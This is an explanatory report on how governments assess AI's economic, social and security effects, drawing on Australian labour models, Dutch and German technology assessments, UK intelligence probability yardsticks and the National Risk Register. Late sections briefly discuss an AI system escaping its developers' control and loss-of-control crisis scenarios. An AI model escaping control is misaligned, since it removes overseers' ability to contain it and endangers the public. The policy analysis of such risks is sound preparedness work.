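Neither Australian model can show whether AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. Lennox and Dixon keep total employment fixed, so everyone who loses a job finds another by assumption. In the agency's model, higher output raises demand for labour until all displaced workers have new jobs. Both assumptions may be reasonable over twenty years, since earlier technologies did not leave most people out of work. But a minister could not use either model to judge how likely a future like Britain's Transformation Economy is.

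### Why exposure is not job loss

A job exposed to AI can gain workers, though newspapers often report exposure as a count of jobs at risk. Suppose that AI cuts the time needed to translate a document by a third and that translators lower their prices accordingly. Their exposure is the same however many more documents clients then order, but their total hours depend on it. If orders rise by 20%, total hours fall by a fifth. If orders rise by 50%, total hours don't change, and if orders double, total hours rise by a third.

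Economists at DEWR separate three effects of a new technology on employment. Displacement removes work that people used to do. Higher productivity makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work that remains. New tasks create work that nobody did before. Together, these effects can raise or lower employment. An exposure score indicates at most the scope for displacement and higher productivity. Some exposed tasks will stay with people for reasons unrelated to cost. Jobs and Skills Australia gives the example of legal judgments, which AI might be able to deliver but people are unlikely to entrust to it.

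Official bodies disagree on how many jobs are exposed, and on which ones. The figure for Australia is 4% of people in highly automatable occupations, whereas PACE (2026), the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, cites an OECD figure of 27% of employment in occupations at the highest risk of automation. By another OECD measure, reported in CIOtrends' Czech trade article *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá*, a quarter of workers were exposed to generative AI in 2022–2024, meaning it could help with at least a fifth of their tasks. The figures differ mostly because they count different things and use different thresholds.

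Official assessments differ on which workers are most at risk from automation, and this matters for retraining. Experts consulted by the OECD rated the automation risk of about a hundred skills and found higher risks in construction, mining, farming and transport than in highly skilled professions. Jobs and Skills Australia, which scored tasks for generative AI alone, found the highest automation scores among clerks, and its model puts construction labourers among those who gain by 2050. A government relying on the Australian results could retrain clerks for construction, while the OECD ratings would suggest that this put them at greater risk.

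### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The newest AI adoption figures differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Among firms with ten or more employees in OECD countries, 20% used AI in 2025, up from 7% in 2021. The share was 52% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). In the ECB's survey of 11 euro area countries, the share of workers who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

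For its December 2026 Economic Outlook, the OECD drew on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it daily for work, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

The choice among these figures can change a projection more than any refinement of the model. In the invented economy, 10% adoption gives a productivity gain of 1.2%, 20% gives 2.4% and 52% gives 6.2%. None of the three is exactly the right input, because the formula needs the share of exposed work that people do with AI. The firm figure may overstate use, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses a chatbot. It may also understate use, because some employees use AI without telling their employer.

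The ECB economists avoided this problem by asking workers how much time they save. The median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Since 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, the saving across all workers is about

0.488 × 0.077 = 0.038, or 3.8% of working hours

This may understate the time workers report saving, because a small group reports very large savings, which raise the average above the median. The roughly 8% of workers who use AI for coding, for example, report saving almost eight hours a week. However, people can misjudge their own speed, as experienced developers did in one trial of AI coding tools. Saved time also raises output only if workers use it to produce something. If they used half of it that way, labour productivity would be 1.9% higher. That is already well above the total gain Acemoglu projects for a decade, even allowing for his different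 measure of productivity.

The OECD estimates that current levels of adoption have created scope for an extra 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year. If the upper figure is right, one year would bring nearly as much as Acemoglu expected in ten. But these are potential gains, which have yet to appear fully in economic data. The OECD also says they depend on firms using AI more widely and intensively, so "current adoption" is slightly misleading.

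### Employment so far

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth.

Many of them are clerical jobs whose share of employment was falling long before ChatGPT, so the gap alone is weak evidence. DEWR therefore compared each of 355 occupations with its own earlier trend, using data from 2015 onwards. By February 2026, an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had about 2% fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. The result is no longer statistically significant if DEWR uses either of two other measures of exposure, or if it leaves the Covid-19 years out of the earlier trend.

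DEWR's result points in the same direction as Jobs and Skills Australia's projection that clerical work will lose out. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because DEWR, Jobs and Skills Australia, and Lennox and Dixon all used the same exposure scores. A mistake in those scores would affect all three studies.

The wider labour market shows little disruption. Australian unemployment was 4.2% in February 2026 and 4.4% in May, according to DEWR, and employment among people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than among older people since ChatGPT's release. The OECD surveyed over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers for *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026. Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff, though the risk appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and for those at large employers. The Economic Outlook reports no evidence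 so far that AI adoption has reduced overall employment, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

There is some evidence of harm to young workers abroad. An American study led by Erik Brynjolfsson found lower employment among young people in occupations highly exposed to AI, and a British study found something similar. Other economists have argued that these occupations also allow more remote work, which may favour established staff over new recruits.

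None of this refutes the projections of later disruption. In the agency's main scenario, Australia reaches half of AI's potential use only in about 2033, and the greatest disruption comes in the middle of the transition. If firms adopt AI slowly, both optimists and pessimists about the 2030s would have expected low unemployment in 2026. DEWR plans to repeat its analysis, and has said it would be more confident that AI is holding back employment if the other exposure measures also produced a significant negative result.

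## Assessing social effects

Economists can express AI's effect on output in percentage points, even when they disagree about the number, but there is no agreed unit for trust in the news, loneliness, or what a pupil learns by writing an essay. Governments that want advice on such effects often turn to technology assessment, which studies a technology's wider effects for a parliament or government, often with public participation. It usually produces a reasoned account, with few numbers and even fewer dates, of what is at stake and what a government could do.

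### Effects without an agreed unit

Researchers can nearly always count something related to a social effect, but the count may rise while the effect stays the same, or may miss the part people care about.

| Effect | Something to count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in information | AI-generated news sites | Whether anyone reads or believes them |
| Education | Marks for essays | Whether pupils can write without AI |
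| Inequality | Gap between high and low incomes | Who does the insecure or distressing work |
| Dependence on AI | Hours of use | Whether people could manage if it stopped |

*Generatieve AI* (2023) is a study by the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch institute for technology assessment. Its English edition of March 2024 cites two counts by NewsGuard, an American watchdog. In August 2023 NewsGuard found 37 websites that used chatbots to copy and rewrite other outlets' articles. By March 2024 it had found 739 AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight. The two counts use different definitions, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth, and neither measures how many people visited the sites.

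Discrimination is hard to assess because there are several measures of it, and they conflict. Suppose an AI tool screens 100 job applicants from each of two towns, and 50 from the first town and 20 from the second are qualified. If the tool picks exactly the qualified people, it is fair by one measure because every qualified applicant gets an interview, but unfair by another because applicants from the first town are two and a half times as likely to get one. The Rathenau Instituut points out that methods for detecting bias rest on different ideas of fairness. Somebody therefore has to decide what level of discrimination is acceptable, and to whom, because more data won't settle the question.

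### The steps of a technology assessment

Assessors start by deciding which questions, fields and values to cover. The Dutch interior ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut for a short study that politicians and officials could use. The institute chose four fields: education and science, defence and cyber security, work, and health care. It judged risks against "public values", meaning things a society considers important enough to protect systematically, such as privacy or equal treatment. Assessors can use such a list to say what counts as a gain or a loss, but not to decide how much privacy is worth giving up for better health care.

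The researchers then searched scientific databases for work on the models' ethical and social risks. ChatGPT had been available for about a year, and they found few studies of real use. Most articles tried to predict what would become possible or discussed the ethics of possible future uses. A review of such articles mainly collects expectations, and several articles that repeat the same expectation do not count as separate evidence for it.

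Interviews can fill gaps in the literature, so it matters whom the assessors ask. The institute interviewed eight experts, including two specialists in ethics and three in law, and held a workshop with 12 civil servants. None of the eight experts is listed as a psychologist, teacher or doctor. Half of the civil servants came from the ministry that commissioned the study. None came from the health ministry, although health care was one of the study's four fields.

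The review process had a similar gap. Two professors of AI reviewed the technical chapter, and another adviser did legal checks on the chapters about values and policy, but the institute names nobody who checked the passages on grief or children's development. Despite its expert review, the technical chapter includes an estimate that GPT-4 might have as many as a quintillion parameters, 10,000 times the rumoured figure in the Australian review. This may be a mistranslation of the English "trillion", because the Dutch word *triljoen* means a quintillion.

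Many technology assessments also include public deliberation, in which ordinary people discuss what they would accept. This matters more for social effects than for technical ones. An engineer can judge better than most people whether a model will make mistakes, but has no special authority on whether children should have artificial friends. The Dutch study relied on literature, experts and officials, without a public panel, but the institute recommended a public debate and planned a four-year programme of dialogues.

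Some deliberation involves only people with a professional stake in the subject. The Rathenau Instituut's *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst* (2026) records that about 25 experts met on 31 March 2026 to discuss policies for generative AI in the research system. They would have known a lot about how laboratories work, but patients and taxpayers, who have an interest in what those laboratories study, might have raised different concerns.

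Finally, the assessors advise politicians. Rapid expert reviews don't normally make recommendations, but the Rathenau Instituut proposed five courses of action. It wanted the government to make it possible to take harmful applications off the market, prepare the law for future developments, invest in international AI policy, support socially responsible AI, and encourage debate on whether people want the technology at all.

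### Three studies and their time horizons

The Dutch institute concluded that generative AI worsens known problems of digital society, such as disinformation and the power of a few technology companies, and adds new ones. It sorted the risks under safety, human-centredness and justice, and treated pressure on democracy as common to all three. Human-centredness was the hardest to handle because its risks did not fit under any single public value, so the institute divided them into cognitive, social and cultural development.

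One example of a cognitive risk is a pupil who has a chatbot write her essays. A skilled writer can use AI to polish her work, but someone who has never written an essay from start to finish may not learn to tell whether one is good. The essay's mark would not show this, because using the chatbot may well raise the mark.

The Rathenau Instituut did not sort these effects by time horizon. It considered the future abilities of AI very uncertain, and some of the harms, such as deepfakes and biased output, were already happening. Organising the study by values also suited politicians better, because they needed to know which laws to examine. The study is therefore a good guide to what a government should watch, but not to which problem would become serious first.

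In a paper on generative AI in science, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) called it worrying that current developments received more attention in the Netherlands than the medium and long term. It responded with backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works back to what has to happen first. In a companion paper, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) set out three desired futures for Dutch science. Backcasting can put actions in order without forecasting when anything will happen, but the order depends on whose desired future the assessors choose.

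The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, worked much faster. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) is dated 21 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch. It covers how the models work and their possible uses and effects. On 26 April, the parliament's committee for education, research and technology assessment used the study as the basis for a public session with invited experts, which parliamentary television broadcast live.

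TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* aimed to derive questions for policy and public debate that could help keep the technology in line with society's values and goals. Albrecht organised the study by subject rather than by period because such questions don't require predicting when developments will happen. They are useful to legislators who have to examine experts within the week. However, nobody can later judge them right or wrong, so readers can learn little from them about how well the office foresaw events.

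The German government was asked whether ChatGPT's risks outweighed its opportunities. It replied, in a printed paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, that the scientific evidence did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of the technical, economic or social effects.

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, had two more years of evidence for its *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025). Researchers from several disciplines covered the technology, the economy, society, regulation and individual sectors. The report is also arranged by subject, so haste cannot be the only reason the earlier studies were not arranged by time period.

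Social effects are hard to date because most have no clear beginning. People lose a skill or stop trusting a newspaper gradually. Assessors could still say more about timing than they usually do, because they can work out when evidence will exist without forecasting how capable AI will become. For example, a child who began using a chatbot for essays at 11, in 2023, will be 18 in 2030, so nobody can measure the effect of a whole secondary education with AI before then.

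### The Collingridge dilemma

The longer a government waits for that evidence, the harder the technology becomes to change, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but its social effects are hard to foresee with enough confidence to justify government action. By the time the effects are visible, businesses, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

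Collingridge gave the example of the car. An early British royal commission thought that its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, which was the problem the commissioners could see. The later effects of mass car ownership were much more serious, but nobody could have predicted them with enough confidence to justify restricting cars at the time. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, and advised governments to prefer choices they could correct cheaply if those choices turned out to be wrong.

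Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, research coordinator Linda Kool argues that politicians need to act now but that their policies will take time to have an effect. Some features of the models are also hard to reverse. According to the Dutch study, a model that has learned from copyrighted work cannot simply unlearn it, and mass adoption could entrench the social norms built into a model.

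Software is easier to change than a road network, though. After Snapchat's chatbot offered to meet children in the real world, the company altered it. A developer can send such a correction to every user at once but cannot change users' habits that way, so the dilemma applies more strongly to dependence on AI than to a chatbot's mistakes.

### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. The Australian review of March 2023 classed risks as technical, social or systemic, with no separate class for companions. Companions are hard to place in these classes because they can harm someone even while working as their makers intended. For example, a user might come to prefer a companion to other people because it is always patient.

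Chatbot companions already existed in March 2023. In 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported on a man who used a chatbot to imitate his dead fiancée. In January 2023 NBC News covered an experiment in which the co-founder of Koko, a mental health app, used GPT-3 to help write supportive messages. Users rated the messages worse once they learned that a machine was involved. Anyone assessing foundation models that March could have found these cases, but not a reliable estimate of how many people would become attached to a chatbot or how that attachment would affect them.

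The Rathenau Instituut gave the subject much more attention than the Australian review had nine months earlier. It listed companionship and entertainment as one of generative AI's four main roles, alongside learning, producing things and solving problems. It asked whether people would stop needing human company or forget how to deal with others, and whether a chatbot that imitates a dead relative helps or hinders grieving. It also urged extra caution with children and called for public debate about romantic relationships with chatbots.

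These were good questions, but the study had little evidence to answer them. Some research suggested that chatbots gave more sympathetic answers to medical questions than doctors did, but a comparison of several chatbots found little evidence of clear benefits. The institute identified a possible effect early but could not estimate its size, so a government that required an estimate before acting would have had to wait.

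As ChatGPT gained users, the average number of interactions per user doubled, according to the Government Office for Science. That figure covers every kind of use, and companionship may be a small part of it. The office also cites several high-profile cases of harm among the growing number of people who turn to AI for emotional support.

Such cases show that serious harm can occur, but not how often it does or how many other people benefit. The British team thinks AI companions may help isolated people, such as some of the elderly. It worries most about long-term reliance on systems that developers have optimised to satisfy the user. Someone who rarely has to deal with a friend's bad mood may become less tolerant and worse at resolving conflicts.

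A simple survey could easily mislead a government by making AI companions look harmful when they have helped. Suppose that companion users score 7 out of 10 on a loneliness scale and other people score 4. If the users scored 8 before they started, and would have stayed at 8 otherwise, the companions have made them less lonely. To detect this, researchers need to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who don't use a companion. A study of whether companions affect how teenagers form adult relationships would take years.

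Meanwhile, the choices become harder. In early 2023 a government could have set age limits or design rules for companions before many people depended on them, but it would have had mostly anecdotes to go on. Three years later it has more evidence, but strict rules would affect more people. Taking a companion off the market, as the first of the Dutch proposals would allow, might hurt the lonely users the government wanted to protect. Rules a government can tighten or relax as studies come in, such as limits on companions for children, fit Collingridge's advice better than a late ban.

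### Companions in the British scenarios

By June 2026, AI companions appeared in two of the five British scenarios for 2030. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on companions for friendship, therapy and romance, which makes these young people less resilient and less motivated to form human relationships. In Take-Off, many young people prefer companions to human friends, which damages social trust and psychological wellbeing.

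Slow Burn has the lowest capability and adoption scores of the five, so the British team evidently doesn't think emotional dependence requires a breakthrough in AI. The adoption score is a poor guide to such dependence. It ranges from limited use to highly autonomous AI embedded throughout the economy and daily life, so a country where cautious firms restrict AI at work can get the lowest score even if its teenagers spend their evenings talking to chatbots.

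The Government Office for Science describes its framing as "techno-political" and acknowledges that the critical uncertainties "do not explicitly focus on societal impacts". It instead discusses social effects under adoption and labour displacement. In the evidence behind the scenarios, a single subtopic out of 28, "societal impacts", covers health, misinformation, inequality, energy use and companions. The office suggests that officials develop subjects such as loneliness, job quality and engagement in education themselves.

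This leaves much of the assessment to the department using the scenarios. A social effect that isn't a critical uncertainty doesn't vary systematically across the set, so officials cannot compare a future in which many teenagers depend on AI companions with an otherwise similar one in which few do. They may also miss the subject if they use only some of the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, left out Slow Burn, and of the three scenarios it kept, only Take-Off mentions companions. Unless the department's own interviews raised the subject, its officials could easily have thought that dependence on companions was a problem only in that extreme future, although the British team considers it plausible even if AI progress slows.

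## Security assessments with stated probabilities

British intelligence analysts who study threats from AI have to estimate how likely a social effect is and when it will arrive, which technology assessors seldom do. Under the common standards of PHIA (2025), the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, each judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. Analysts should also be able to think of events that would contradict the judgement.

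### From evidence to a judgement

The steps are easiest to follow in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covering the next two years. Its analysts combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, so they depend more on the analysts' wording than readers of an academy's report do.

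The analysts divided attackers into three groups by skill and resources, and estimated how much AI would help each group with five activities, including deceiving people and making malicious software. They graded the help as minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift or significant uplift.

| Group | Deceiving people | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
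| Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base |

The grades measure how much each group improves, so a novice who improves a great deal may still be a smaller threat than a state that improves slightly. One entry for highly capable states gives a probability where the others give a size, so readers can't compare it with the rest of its column. The NCSC also wrote that any gain in malicious software was highly likely to be limited to attackers who were already capable, yet the table gives novices a larger gain than organised criminals. The phrase "from a low base" may explain part of this, but a police force deciding which group to watch would get different answers from the text and the table.

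The NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI advanced enough to transform society, and advised keeping this assumption under review. Stating the assumption was good practice, since PHIA encourages analysts to identify the assumptions their judgements depend on. But every probability in the document is conditional on there being no such breakthrough, so the probabilities don't account for the most dangerous possibility.

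### The probability yardstick

According to the UK government, Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common vocabulary for likelihood in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now use an updated version. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current probability ranges.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
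| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The yardstick should also stop them from writing that something "might happen", which sounds like a judgement but doesn't commit them to anything.

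The seven ranges cover only 70 of the 100 percentage points. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 22% chance must round down to "highly unlikely" or up to "unlikely". The gaps matter little because few people could justify choosing 20% over 25%.

Analysts should also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Suppose two analysts each call an attack "unlikely", meaning a probability of about 30%. The first has years of reports on the group concerned, and the second has two rumours. One new report should change the second analyst's estimate much more than the first's. A minister who knows how confident each analyst is can act on the first estimate and wait for better evidence before acting on the second.

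### One judgement worked through

In May 2025 the NCSC said in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely" to be developed by 2027, which means a 25% to 35% chance on the yardstick.

Even the bottom of the range, a one-in-four chance, is too large to ignore. If such attacks would cost a company £100 million and a defence would prevent the whole loss, the defence is worth up to £25 million at that probability. A board that took "unlikely" to mean "not going to happen" would make the mistake of spending nothing on it.

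The date is less clear than the probability, because "to 2027" could mean until the first day of that year, about 20 months after publication, or until the last, about 32 months after. If the chance is constant over time, a 30% probability is equivalent to about 19% a year over 20 months, but only about 13% a year over 32 months.

The NCSC gave no confidence rating, although the government had published its guidance on confidence two months earlier. Neither the 2024 assessment nor the government's 2023 assessment of generative AI contains one. In the same document, the NCSC called technical surprise "likely", so it estimated a 55% to 75% chance of being surprised. That suggests low or moderate confidence on any question about how far AI will advance.

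One outcome cannot prove a judgement of "unlikely" wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Checking the analysts' accuracy requires many such judgements. If they call 20 developments unlikely, between five and seven should occur. They would have overestimated the risk if none did and underestimated it if 12 did.

Some judgements have a condition attached, and people who quote them often leave it out. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or did not change. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance of that, and that the systems would be no more vulnerable otherwise. The overall chance is then between

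0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

which is roughly "unlikely". Dropping the condition would raise the judgement by a whole step on the yardstick.

### The government's three assessments

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* came out in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit. It was an annex to the government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that did not represent official policy. The assessment stopped at 2025 because progress was rapid and experts did not agree on how to measure models. It excluded military uses.

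Their central judgement was that over the next 18 months generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They expected digital risks such as fraud and cyber attacks to be the most likely and the most damaging, and risks to political systems to become as significant by 2025. They thought generative AI could help terrorists with tasks such as propaganda and planning, but the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks.

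The judgements vary a lot in quality. The assessors considered it highly unlikely that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025, which is specific enough to check. They also wrote that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which could hardly turn out false and doesn't help anyone prepare. They did not use the yardstick for synthetic media, such as deepfakes, writing only that it "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026.

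In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years. It expected AI to help attackers mainly to deceive people, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. By May 2025 its emphasis had changed, and it judged that the most significant development to 2027 would highly likely be AI that helped attackers find and exploit flaws in software. PHIA asks analysts to state how their key judgements have changed since earlier assessments. The NCSC said that its new assessment built on the old one, but it did not explain the change in emphasis, which a security manager with a fixed budget would probably most want to understand.

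The later assessment also predicted a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Five of the assessment's six key judgements include the words "almost certainly", mostly about the direction of change. The forecast that threats will become more frequent would fit a 2% or a 200% increase in attacks, which would call for very different budgets.

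Ireland's equivalent, the *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (NCSC Ireland, 2025), identifies geopolitics, evolving technology and supply chains as systemic risks. It makes five recommendations, including better detection of attacks and more investment in national cyber capacity. Its key findings attach no date or probability to the three risks, so they are harder to check than the British judgements. However, the Irish assessment gives ministers a list of actions, whereas the British one rates an attack as "unlikely" and leaves ministers to work out the response.

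### Parliament's view of catastrophic risk

*Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024) looks three years ahead and draws on testimony from 41 expert witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence. The committee used the national risk register's impact scale, in which a catastrophic event kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. It expected the most immediate security risks to range from minor to moderate, which on that scale means up to 200 deaths or costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

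The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule them out. "Not likely" isn't a term on the yardstick, and could mean anything from 1% to 50%. The summary and the chapter on risk also set different thresholds for a catastrophe. The summary refers to more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, but the chapter joins deaths and damage with "and/or" and puts the damage at £10 billion. Under the chapter's wording, a computer failure that cost £12 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

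The committee cited its hearings and five written submissions, three of them from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, for the view that catastrophes were less likely within three years. It had itself warned that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk. The companies knew their own models better than anyone and may well have been right, but the conclusion would be stronger if it relied less on their evidence.

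The committee was much more dismissive of existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life. It considered it "almost certain" that no such event would occur within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. If these words have their official meanings, the second statement gives an 80% to 90% chance of no such event in ten years, and therefore a 10% to 20% chance of one. The committee can't have meant this, because in the same paragraph it described the likelihood of such an event as a "remote chance", which is 5% at most, and elsewhere it called wider concerns about the subject exaggerated. Subtracting a reassuring probability from 100% is a quick way to check whether its author has thought about the number.

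Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that catastrophic AI risks, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish indicators as a priority. This was perhaps its most useful recommendation, because a government can watch for signs that a risk is rising even if it can't estimate the probability.

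| Assessment | Published | Period | Central judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, generative AI | October 2023 | To 2025 | More likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones |
| NCSC | January 2024 | Two years | Almost certain to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks |
| House of Lords committee | February 2024 | Three years | Catastrophic risks not likely, but possible |
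| NCSC | May 2025 | To 2027 | Almost certain to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective; fully automated advanced attacks unlikely |

A later survey produced far more alarming figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continued. They were considering events with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

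1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

The figure implied by the survey is lower, because one disaster could belong to several risk categories. The definition also has two thresholds, a worldwide loss of $100 billion and a million deaths. The first is far less extreme, and the headline result doesn't show which one the experts had in mind.

### How the risk register scores events

The National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register, cover serious dangers to Britain, from floods to terrorism. Government departments propose a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, and panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge it. The 2026 register contains 95 risks, according to the UK government. Officials consider seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences determine the score. The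 table gives the 2026 likelihood bands and the 2023 register's impact thresholds, which the Lords committee reproduced.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

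Each threshold for likelihood and for deaths is five times the one below it. A risk that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact therefore has roughly the same expected number of deaths as one that scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. This comparison is unreliable for the highest impact score, which has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,500 people and one that killed 15 million would both score 5.

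The register's likelihood scale also doesn't fit well with the yardstick. A 30% chance is "unlikely" on the yardstick but gets the highest likelihood score in the register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a 5% to 25% chance of a serious cyber attack on data centres as "highly unlikely", whereas the government's guide labels the same band "High". Both descriptions make sense, because a one-in-ten chance that would be low in a weather forecast is high for an emergency planner when a city could lose its water supply.

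Officials score only acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, and keep AI on a separate list of chronic risks. The department responsible for each acute risk has to show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. But an AI system that escaped its developers' control would itself be an acute emergency. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether such events would appear in the next register. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that they were in a separate AI risk register kept by the science and technology department.

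### The case for planning by capability

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this system misses the AI events that would matter most, because officials predict which dangers are most likely and most severe, then prepare for those. According to the paper, the national assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual probability below 1 in 100,000. It notes that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, yet British plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

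The criticism of the horizon is partly out of date. Officials now apply the two-year period only to malicious acts and assess accidents over five years. Accidents would presumably include an AI system that escaped control by itself. The likelihood floor probably excludes very little. A chance of one in 100,000 a year comes to 0.005% over five years, which is one-fortieth of the upper limit of the register's lowest band. Mengesha and colleagues themselves cite forecasts that put the probability of severe AI events well above the floor. The decision to treat AI as a chronic risk seems to matter more than either the horizon or the floor.

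Even a five-year horizon can be too short, because preparation can take longer than that. Suppose a government needs six years to build secure laboratories and train their staff for a biological attack, but officials assess only the risk of an attack within the next two years. The attack would first appear in their assessment four years after preparation should have begun.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a three-step method that starts with what a government must be able to do. The first step is to collect varied scenarios from four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, which gives eight combinations. Their library has 28 scenarios, fewer than the 32 possible combinations.

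They then list 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For every scenario, raters decide whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, the government picks a rule for choosing capabilities, such as favoring those that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or those that are indispensable in the worst cases.

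Mengesha and colleagues tested this on 13 of the 65 capabilities. All but one generally needed advance preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The researchers therefore suggest that a government could act before it agrees on how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept. It could start cheaply by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its working relationships with AI companies and allies.

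That agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five accept a capability with a middling effectiveness score and so were likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, and it gives a very different result. Under that rule, getting institutions to act together qualifies in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment qualifies in 32%. A government would still have to choose between measures that help a little in many crises and measures that stop a few.

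The method doesn't avoid probabilities either. Counting scenarios without weights treats them all as equally important, so adding five more about loss of control would push containment up the list. The paper acknowledges this. Its authors also chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted the same combination, and they rated the cases themselves, with at most two ratings per case. The paper presents the rankings as an illustration of the method, and a ministry shouldn't use them to set a budget.

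### The case for the present method

The register's defenders can reply that it was meant to cover a representative range of risks, not every danger. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes this range as one that planners can use whatever the cause of an emergency. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI-enabled attack cut the power. Planning for consequences that different emergencies share also protects against dangers nobody has imagined, and it doesn't require predicting what future models will be able to do.

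Likelihood scores also help governments set priorities. No government can afford to prepare for every severe scenario, and officials who use the scores have to explain why they would fund a flood barrier before an AI emergency team, or the reverse.

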